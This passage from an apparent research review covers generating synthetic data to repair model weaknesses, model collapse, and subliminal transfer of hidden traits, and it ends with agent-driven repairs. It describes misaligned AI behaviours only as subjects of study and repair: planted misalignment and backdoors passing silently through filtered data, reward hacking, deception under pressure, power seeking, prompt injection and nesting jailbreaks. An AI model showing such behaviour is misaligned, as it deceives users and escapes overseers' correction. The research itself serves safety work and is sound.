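| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 35.4 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Granite 3 8B | MATH | 18.0 | 24.0 | 28.2 |
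| Granite 3.1 8B | MATH | 20.0 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 11.0 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

The average gain was 18.4 points, but random seeds alone produced 16.2 of them, so targeting accounts for only about an eighth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from Mistral-Large, which wrote every solution, and from practice with this type of problem.

Targeting seems to matter more when there is less data. With 500 problems, Mistral 7B reached 62.0% on GSM8K using sparse regions and 35.4% using random seeds. The 35.4% figure needs checking because it is exactly the model's accuracy before any training, whereas 500 random problems nearly doubled its score on MATH. In the other five comparisons at this size, the advantage of sparse regions was 2 to 6 points. With 1,000 problems, Granite 3.1 scored higher on MATH using random seeds (35.7%) than using sparse regions (32.1%).

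Even the advantage that remains may not come from the sparse regions. For the control, the teacher was given one problem and wrote a similar one, while for sparse regions it blended two. Blending might produce more useful problems from any region, and a control that blended pairs from crowded regions would settle this. Jayaraman and colleagues also drew their seeds from MetaMathQA, a collection built by rewriting GSM8K and MATH training problems, so the problems in both tests are new but similar in kind to the seeds.

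### Learning from failed attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem and a checker rewards correct answers. The model learns from its own solutions, so it copies less of the teacher's ability. In a common form, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward $r_i$ is above the average for that problem, $\bar r$, and less likely if it is below.

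If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing. When a model makes eight attempts at a problem it can solve 1% of the time, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them succeeds. If it can solve the problem 20% of the time, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 83%. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, and some training methods skip them.

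SwS, a method that Liang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a model's failures to diagnose its weaknesses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes how SwS records the problems on which accuracy stays low and declines over repeated passes through the data, then generates new problems aimed at the same weaknesses. The new problems can help only if the model sometimes solves them, so generating problems as hard as the originals would add little. WebRL similarly creates new tasks from the failed interactions of models that operate websites.

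Even with a checker, a teacher model is often still needed to supply the correct answer for each generated problem. Developers also have to decide how much of the training to devote to failures. Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on the examples a model can learn the most from may weaken its learning of rare cases.

Rao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *APT*, train on the wrong answers directly. The model answers questions from an existing training set, and a second model scores the answers. Each low-scoring answer $a$ forms a preference pair with the correct answer $y$ to the same question $x$. Because a good model makes few errors, APT also retrieves an equal number of similar questions from other datasets and pairs them in the same way. Training then lowers

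$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\lambda \ln\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \ln\frac{p_\theta(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the model gave an answer before this round of training, $p_\theta$ is the probability now, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes in these probabilities, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.22 if the correct answer becomes twice as likely and the wrong one half as likely. But it also falls to 0.22 if the correct answer becomes half as likely and the wrong one drops to an eighth. To prevent this, Rao and colleagues add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct answer. They then collect new errors and repeat.

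They tested APT on two 7-billion-parameter models that had already been trained on mathematics, code and general instructions. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost, with Llama-2 before the slash and Mistral after it.

| Source of the failures | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | +5.1 / +3.6 | +1.1 / +2.2 | +5.1 / +0.6 |
| Coding tasks | +0.7 / +2.0 | +3.4 / +6.0 | +5.2 / +1.2 |
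| General instructions | +0.6 / +1.4 | +2.4 / +3.9 | +5.9 / +5.0 |

For both models, each ability improved most after training on failures of its own kind. The other two entries in each column are a rough untargeted control, although the three training sets differ in size. Judged against them, targeting explains most of Llama-2's gain in mathematics but very little of its gain in following instructions, since training on arithmetic failures helped almost as much. Average scores on general tasks stayed the same or rose slightly.

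Much of the improvement appears to come from the wrong answers in the preference pairs. When Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on failures and retrieved examples without preference pairs, its mathematics score fell from 34.1 to 32.6, but with the pairs it rose to 39.2. The datasets already contained correct answers, so no teacher model wrote new solutions, though models such as GPT-4 had written part of the retrieval pool.

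### A security flaw with 21 examples

Generated examples look most useful when real ones are very scarce. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, trained a small code model, UniXcoder, to decide whether a function contains a security flaw. They merged seven public datasets but found only 21 examples of hard-coded credentials, where a programmer writes a password into the program itself.

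Li and colleagues generated more examples by using a language model in four roles. The first proposed an application and a way to attack it, the second wrote code vulnerable to that attack, the third found and fixed the flaw, and the fourth checked both versions. They added 100 generated examples for each of the 25 most dangerous types of flaw. Accuracy on hard-coded credentials rose from 0.60 to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.50, and overall accuracy rose from 0.767 to 0.874.

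For each type, the test contains 50 flawed functions and 50 repaired ones, so the model classified 23 more functions out of 100 correctly, which is too many to be chance. But all 25 types received the same number of examples, and no control model was trained on an equal amount of untargeted data, so the experiment compares generated data with none. The gain for credentials was about twice the average, which suggests that the rarest type benefited more than most.

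The source of the test functions is a bigger problem. With only 21 real examples available, at least 29 of the 50 flawed functions must be synthetic, and Li and colleagues made them with the same framework as the new training data. They removed duplicates, but different functions from one generator may still share a style. The image classifier had this problem when it recognised almost every new Qwen-Image picture but hardly any photographs. In Li and colleagues' own tests on real code, UniXcoder trained on one public dataset was right on 77.6% of held-out functions from that dataset but only 51.9% of the independent benchmark. Separate scores for the real and the generated functions would show how much of the rise to 0.83 carries over to real programs.

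### Grammar repaired with 1% of the training text

The best-controlled of these repairs is also the narrowest. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small from scratch on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They tested it on BLiMP, which pairs a grammatical sentence with an almost identical ungrammatical one. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The model scored below 50% on nine of the 67 constructions.

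For each of the nine constructions, the researchers replaced 1% of the web text with documents written by GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, and trained again from scratch. They gave GPT-OSS 120B a template of the construction and asked for natural writing in varied genres, which produced about 3,000 sentences containing the construction. As a control, they replaced the same amount of web text with untargeted text written by a model. Their detailed results provide a second control, because they also tested each model trained on text for one construction on the other eight.

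| Construction | Before | Untargeted synthetic text | Text for other constructions | Text for this construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only … ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 26.1–45.4 | 69.4 |
| "There" with "all" or "every" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 6.5–21.8 | 51.8 |
| "Who" or "that" before a long clause with a gap | 23.8 | 24.6 | 23.3–33.3 | 41.2 |
| Questions with "ever" | 30.8 | 25.2 | 19.2–38.3 | 44.2 |
| "It's himself that …" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 28.1–50.8 | 78.9 |
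| Questions with a clause as subject | 40.4 | 31.3 | 36.1–49.5 | 52.2 |
| "She would buy what car?" | 45.3 | 44.6 | 36.2–55.9 | 63.2 |
| "Which books did she buy and he read?" | 46.5 | 40.7 | 42.1–56.2 | 62.4 |
| "The women who met the boy blamed themselves" | 49.0 | 50.4 | 44.9–51.9 | 46.0 |

The model improved on eight of the nine constructions. For each of these eight, training on text written for that construction worked better than training on untargeted text or on text written for any other construction. This rules out the larger model's prose as the cause of the gains and makes luck a very unlikely explanation, even though the paper reports only one result for each condition.

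The model did not learn every construction on which it improved, however. Only four ended clearly above chance. Two others, at 51.8% and 52.2%, are indistinguishable from guessing with 1,000 pairs per construction, and two remained below 50%. In the last four cases, the model had mostly lost a wrong preference without gaining the right one.

The construction that didn't improve requires the model to link "themselves" to "women" rather than to the nearer noun, "boy". Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the distracting noun and the distance between the two linked words make the rule hard to learn, and that the model may need far more examples.

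More ordinary text did not reliably substitute for targeted sentences. Accuracy on "It's himself that …" stayed at 36.2% with 100 times as much web text, while about 30 targeted sentences raised it to 72.3%. Llama-3 70B, a model more than 500 times larger, scored only 49.6%. But more web text did raise accuracy on "Only … ever" from 20.9% to 57.8%.

The repairs were specific to their constructions. The test sentences were new but followed the template given to the generator. Training on text with "Only … ever" didn't improve accuracy on "ever" in questions (29.2%, against 30.8% before), and training on text with "It's himself that …" left accuracy on the sentence about the women at 49.9%. Average accuracy over all 67 constructions held steady or rose slightly, but accuracy on individual constructions could fall. After training on text with questions like "She would buy what car?", the model's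 accuracy on irregular adjectives such as "broken" fell from 91.4% to 74.1%.

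## What generated data inherits from the model that made it

Generated examples can pass on the generator's flaws along with the skill a developer wants to teach. Whatever the generator gets wrong or rarely produces will also be wrong or rare in the repair data. If the repaired model then generates the data for the next repair, the gaps can grow with each round. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of rare cases and diversity when models train repeatedly on model-made data.

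### Why rare cases vanish first

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the brightness of photographs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Night photographs are those more than two standard deviations darker than average, which is 2.3% of them. The "model" consists of just a mean and a standard deviation:

1. Take $n = 10$ photographs and fit a curve to their brightness values $x_i$, using $\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum x_i$ and $\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \hat\mu)^2$.
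2. Draw ten new values from the fitted curve and discard the old ones.
3. Fit a new curve to the new values, and repeat.

On average, each round keeps only $1 - 1/n$ of the variance, here 90%, because ten values lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Dividing by $n-1$ corrects this average but doesn't stop the shrinkage in a typical run, because random errors multiply. For example, a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the starting value. The table shows the typical spread (the geometric mean over many runs) and how it affects two kinds of picture if the mean stays at 0.

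| Round | Standard deviation | Within 1 of the original mean | Night photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 68% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 79% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 95% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 99.7% | practically none |

After two rounds, the night photographs' share has fallen by almost three quarters, and ordinary pictures have become more common. This happens much more slowly with larger samples. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the standard deviation of a sample of size $n$ takes roughly $n$ rounds to shrink to zero, so with 1,000 photographs it would take about a thousand rounds.

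The same paper finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Suppose each round draws a new dataset of the same size using the frequencies in the previous one, so a case that disappears can't come back. A case that occurs once at the start has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. The chance is about 18% for a case that occurs ten times and practically zero for one that occurs a hundred times.

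This matters for repair because weak spots are often rare cases, such as the estimated ten sad, brown-skinned faces with red hair in SafeFix's training set. Real generators probably lose such cases faster than this calculation suggests, because they are biased toward typical pictures from the start.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained on their predecessors' output lose the tails of the original distribution. They saw this in simple statistical models, image generators and language models. In each round, data from the latest model replaced the earlier data, as in the bell-curve example.

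Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to what they already have. They trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write a dataset of the same size to train the next. The error on real stories rose every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on an equally large but fully generated dataset still got worse, though more slowly, so the size of the dataset doesn't explain the difference.

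Their analysis of linear regression shows why. With $d$ input features, $T$ examples per round and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

If data accumulates, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the dataset, so its noise moves the model $1/i$ as far as the first round's and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. After ten rounds, the squared error is 1.55 times its first-round value, and it never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that value. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, the squared error after ten rounds is 10 times its first-round value.

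Generating much more data each round also helps. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to the new randomness in every round. In its example of estimating an average, doubling the sample each round limits the final error to twice that of a single round. But after ten doublings, the sample would be 1,024 times its original size.

The dispute has since shifted to how realistic the assumptions are. In 2025, Dohmatob and colleagues argued that collapse can persist unless the generated share of the data shrinks towards zero. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises other analyses, according to which the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

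Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four definitions and use the term for error that grows without limit. A model can avoid that and still lose rare cases, as their experiment with generated faces shows. Accumulating data slowed the rise in error considerably, and the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A bound on average error would therefore be of little help to someone repairing a classifier that fails on people with glasses.

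### Aiming each round at the weak skills

A model that writes its own practice problems tends to write the kind it can already solve. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on an accumulated set of generated mathematics problems and compared its skills before and after. Some strong skills, such as handling money, improved further, while weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got worse.

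Their method, KITE, tries to prevent this by measuring the weaknesses before each round. A language model tags every training problem with the skills it requires. KITE then assumes that a model solves a problem 90% of the time if it has mastered all the required skills, and 10% of the time otherwise. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to calculate how likely the model is to have mastered each skill. If the model fails problems that need algebra and scheduling but solves those that need only scheduling, it probably hasn't mastered algebra.

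The model then writes 2,000 new problems for its weak skills. To keep it from repeating familiar ones, KITE multiplies the probability of each possible next token by $r^{0.75}$, where $r$ is the token's rank, and rescales the results. This raises the probability of the tenth most likely token by a factor of 5.6 relative to that of the first.

Next, the model answers each problem ten times, and KITE estimates how many different answers the model gives a substantial probability. This score is meant to be low when the ten answers agree. KITE selects 500 problems from the middle 60% of scores, on the reasoning that the rest are too easy or too hard. However, this also excludes many problems that the model consistently gets wrong, which may be the ones needed for a repair.

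A separate model, gpt-5-mini, checks the answers. Finally, Luo and colleagues fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the human data plus all the problems generated so far. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds. Self-Instruct generates problems without a diagnosis, and CDS targets weak skills but doesn't select by uncertainty. Both also keep the human data.

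| Model | Before | Human data only | Self-Instruct | CDS | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 |

Self-Instruct, which generates untargeted problems, scored slightly below human data alone for every model. Targeting weak skills removed that loss but added almost no further gain. Only KITE clearly beat human data, by an average of 0.8 points. When Luo and colleagues removed the weakness diagnosis from KITE, the average score for Llama-3-8B fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy kept rising for nine rounds, by less each time.

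These gains are small, and one baseline raises doubts about the data. For two of the five models, ToEdit, a method that edits generated text, got the same scores as human data alone on all four benchmarks, to two decimal places. Separate training runs would hardly ever match that closely. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure the individual skills again after using KITE, so the results don't show whether algebra and scheduling recovered. Since gpt-5-mini checked the answers, the model wasn't learning from its own output alone.

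### Traits that the text does not show

Even varied, correct examples can pass on unwanted traits from the model that generated them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any references to owls and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to behave badly passed on their behaviour in the same way.

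Their explanation starts from the parameters that teacher and student share. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the common starting point by a small change $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its parameters, so that the teacher's outputs differ by $J\Delta$. If the student minimises the squared difference from those outputs, its first training step is $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

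$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never starts by moving away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because the same change $\Delta$ could then have a different effect.

Filtering the content doesn't help if the trait affects only the choice between equally acceptable outputs. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained suspicious words. A student model trained on the rest named dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was still 18 points when every original sentence insulted dolphins. Preferences for other animals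 transferred less well, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

The effect also occurs outside artificial tasks. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new fine-tuning tasks, including summarisation, although there whales transferred almost completely and giraffes didn't transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends it to letter counting, a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent task, but notes that success depended heavily on the exact setup.

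### How much depends on a shared base model?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student models had in common. They trained small language models on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal and from neutral teachers. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control student did, and by how much.

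| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four conditions exceeded chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model, but sharing one makes it far stronger. In larger models, the effect may not transfer between different base models at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student through numbers. Using a different generator is therefore a useful precaution when the student learns from text. It may help less when the student learns from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, because Tang and colleagues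 found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs in that setting.

One test also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, matching only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, these random lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, even though a person inspecting them one by one would find nothing to reject.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, transfer depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the parameters, but they only tested this in a very small model. LoRA is common (Luo and colleagues used it for KITE), so the finding offers developers limited reassurance.

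### When the generator or validator has the same fault

A generator can also reproduce the fault the developer is trying to repair. If a classifier fails on a group because photographs of that group are rare, such photographs are probably rare in the generator's training data too. Xu and colleagues say that image generators render skin tone and hair colour unreliably, and their face repair targeted both attributes.

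A biased validator can undo part of the repair even if the generator's pictures are all correct. Suppose the generator makes 1,000 correct pictures of sad people with light skin and 1,000 with brown skin, and the validator recognises sadness in 95% of the first set but only 60% of the second. It then accepts 950 and 600, so the group that needed more examples gets 37% fewer. The accepted pictures of brown-skinned people probably also show the most exaggerated expressions. If the developer uses the same validator to select the test pictures, the subtle expressions will be missing there too, and the repair will look more effective than it is.

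Language models used as validators pose a similar problem. In the KITE experiments, gpt-5-mini checked the training answers and also judged test answers that simple matching couldn't settle. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could carry over. A developer can look for such bias by having people label a sample of real examples from each group, then comparing the validator's error rates across groups.

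Repeated rounds would make the problem worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that model collapse may affect low-resource languages and marginalised communities earlier and more severely, because the data often covers them thinly.

### One repair or many

A single repair that adds some generated examples to real data carries little risk of model collapse, which takes repeated rounds of training on generated data. In a small fine-tuning test, *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of accuracy from a single generation of model-written text. Low variety is still a concern within the weak slice, where generated examples may far outnumber real ones.

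Biased generators, biased validators and subliminal learning can all cause damage in the first round of retraining. The teachers in the subliminal learning experiments had strong, deliberately planted traits, so an ordinary model's milder quirks probably have a smaller effect. The risk is greatest when a model generates its own repair data, because the teacher and student are then the same model.

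Over many rounds of training on generated data, planted traits usually fade or hold steady. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained fresh copies of a model on documents written by the previous copy. A trait such as misalignment grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits did grow reliably when each round continued training the previous round's model, teaching it to prefer its own answers to the original model's. For repeated repairs, it therefore seems safer to restart from the original model each time and include all the real data. That requires knowing which data is real, and text from the web may already contain model output. *SynthSentry* screens for this by comparing a text collection's statistics with those of text written before generators were common.

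A trait can also persist without showing up in tests. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a love of owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, using only filtered numbers. Owls appeared in 55.6% of the first generation's answers and 21.1% of the tenth's, but in none of 300 answers from the original model. Two of the three chains started from teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait.

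## Automated repair of unwanted behaviour in language models

In most repairs so far, people decided which data to generate and how to train on it. In two projects from Anthropic's fellows programme, agents made these decisions. Agents are language models that use software tools and work through many steps on their own. They had to correct unwanted behaviour, such as sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user who is wrong, rather than teach a missing skill. A3, the system from the first project, generates data and tunes the training settings. In the second project, the agents also devised the training method.

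### From one bad answer to a training set

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, started from a single bad answer and the request that produced it. The system then works as follows:

1. **Guess the trigger.** A model describes the failure and forms a hypothesis about what in the request caused it.
2. **Vary the guess.** Each new hypothesis makes at most two changes to an earlier one, in the topic or the structure of the request. The agent sees how often the model failed on every earlier hypothesis.
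3. **Write requests.** For each hypothesis, a generator writes 20 requests that should trigger the bad behaviour and 20 harmless counterparts.
4. **Set some hypotheses aside.** About 70% of the material goes to training and 20% to validation, both from the same hypotheses. The other 10% comes from hypotheses that the training data doesn't cover.
5. **Tune the mix.** The agent fine-tunes the model with LoRA, looks at the results and tries again. It adjusts the learning rate, the number of passes, the weight of each hypothesis and the share of ordinary data.

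Zhang and colleagues ran ten rounds of hypotheses for each behaviour, which produced 50 to 60 hypotheses and 2,000 to 2,400 requests, and then ran 30 rounds of tuning. The ordinary data paired general requests with the target model's answers from before the repair, a form of replay.

The harmless counterparts are meant to keep the model from learning a crude rule. In most of the sycophancy conversations, the model gives a correct answer and the user rejects it. A model trained only on these could score perfectly by never changing its answer, even when the answer was wrong. In the counterparts, the model's first answer is wrong and the user rightly corrects it. Because the user objects in both kinds of conversation, the model has to distinguish valid objections from invalid ones. Healthy lungs with chest drains serve the same purpose in the X-ray example.

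A3 also targeted political bias and "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several tricks in one request to extract harmful content. The harmless counterparts were factual questions that the model should answer without hedging, for political bias, and safe questions wrapped in the same tricks, for jailbreaks. Each repair therefore has two error rates: the safety failure rate, which is the share of harmful requests that still produce the bad behaviour, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests on which the model is too defensive. A model that refuses everything has a safety failure rate of 0% but a false positive rate of 100%. The agent aimed to minimise false positives while keeping the safety failure rate below 5% and losing at most one point on general benchmarks.

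### What A3 repaired

On the sycophancy hypotheses set aside for testing, the repaired Qwen-2.5-7B failed on 5.3% of harmful requests and was too defensive on 1.1% of harmless ones. With 20 well-chosen examples in the prompt and no retraining, the failure rate was 35%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the repaired models on other researchers' benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which measure general knowledge and reasoning.

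| Benchmark | Original model | After sycophancy repair | After political repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | – | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| GPQA | 31.5% | 33.5% | 31.2% |

The repair removed 38% of the sycophantic answers on the outside benchmark, which is a substantial gain but far from the 5.3% failure rate on A3's own test. The same system wrote the training requests and the set-aside hypotheses, so they probably resemble each other more than either resembles the outside benchmark. Testing on set-aside hypotheses is harder than testing on new examples of hypotheses used in training, but it can't replace a test from another source. The general benchmarks show no sign of damage, although their margins of error (about 2.5 points) are too wide to confirm that the loss stayed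 within one point.

Choosing new requests based on earlier results seems to help, but the evidence doesn't isolate that effect. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many jailbreak requests as they needed, without adapting them to earlier results. They kept the tenth that drew the worst answers, rewrote those answers and trained on them. The model still failed on 19% of the validation requests and 12.7% of the set-aside ones, well above the 5% target. This method lacked both the adaptive hypotheses and the repeated reweighting of the data, so either could explain the higher failure rates.

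Zhang and colleagues got an even worse result when they fine-tuned the Qwen model on sycophancy data that Wei and colleagues had published in 2023. The model became more sycophantic on A3's tests and on an outside benchmark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that A3's data is more comprehensive. That may be right, but they reused the settings that the agent had found best for A3's data, and Wei's data might have needed different ones.

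Their own experiment with Llama-3.1-8B shows how much the settings can matter. When they carried over the settings for the random data mix from Qwen, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%, close to the score expected from guessing on a test with ten options per question. That mix contained 15% ordinary data. The agent ended up with 85% ordinary data and 15% repair data. This prevented the forgetting, but the safety failure rate fell by only a little over two points and the false positive rate by about six. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing safety data into a model's general training, which usually only its developer can do, instead of adding it to a finished model.

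### Letting agents devise the method

A3 retrains models with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents choose the method too. For each of ten unwanted behaviours, the researchers picked a small open model that clearly showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the research literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and post the score where the other agents could see it.

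The score combines three to five benchmarks per behaviour. For each benchmark $b$, it measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the repair closed, and then takes the geometric mean:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b} \qquad\qquad \text{total} = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its gap to 1.0. If a repair closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is only 20%. The total score is the geometric mean, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on another.

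Chen and colleagues banned the use of benchmark data and of training data generated by Claude or any model larger than the one being repaired. A second copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before the code could run. The ban on stronger models means the gains can't come from imitating a better model, so the results are easier to interpret than those of most repairs that use generated text. The table gives Chen and colleagues' figures for the best method for each behaviour.

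| Behaviour | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Gives in to disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
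| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents' best method for reducing deception targeted a failure in Gemma-2-2B. The model named Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but named Sydney if the user offered a tip for a pleasing answer or if the passage it was continuing already gave that answer. The method collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. Some training passages contained a false statement, which the model had to correct, while otherwise identical passages contained a true one, which it had to accept. This pairing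 kept the model from succeeding by contradicting everything. The agent also added harmless formatting instructions that the model had to obey, to keep it from ignoring everything that follows a question. The full set had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples.

### Better data or a better objective?

Chen and colleagues examined whether the agents succeeded because they wrote good data or because they found good ways to train on it. They did this for sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B by restricting what the agents could use.

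| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data, including generated examples | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Freedom to generate data achieved nothing measurable as long as the agents had to use ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from a different training objective. In one version that an agent recorded, a frozen copy of the original model sees the plain question, while the model in training sees the same question with the user's pressure added. Training then lowers

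$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{pressured}}, a_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{plain}}, a_{<t})\big)$$

where $a_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. The divergence KL is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability. Ordinary fine-tuning only tells the model which token came next, while this objective also tells it how likely each alternative should be. The best unrestricted method improved the frozen copy as well, by shifting its internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy.

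This comparison covers one behaviour, one small model and one run per row, so the two lowest scores may differ by chance. The gap between 4.5% and 18.7% is less likely to be due to chance. For most of the ten behaviours, the highest-scoring methods used no more training examples than the lowest-scoring ones, so the amount of data didn't seem to matter much.

Almost all (98%) of the agents' sycophancy methods followed the approach of Wei and colleagues, whose dataset had worsened results in the A3 experiment. But the agents used the target model's own answers and could tune the settings to suit those answers, so the approach itself may not have caused the poor result in A3.

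Even the best sycophancy repair worked unevenly across benchmarks. It closed 67.7% of the gap on one and 33.3% on another. If these figures belong to the method that scored 26.4%, it could have closed only about 8% of the gap on the third.

### Do the repairs hold up elsewhere?

Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. It had to involve the same cause as the other benchmarks but a different setting. They distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, for example, and wouldn't expect a repair of the first to fix the second. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark moved from plain text to an agent using tools. The test for power seeking was milder, using new games from a collection that the agents had already optimised on. The highest-scoring method improved the held-out result for all ten behaviours.

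For each behaviour, they then used the held-out benchmark to choose one of the leading methods and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains held in the larger models too, even though some came from a different developer. However, none had more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The last check used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the behaviour over one, three or five turns. A judge rates the worst moment from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every behaviour and conversation length. This is the cleanest test in the study because the audits were not used to choose the ten methods.

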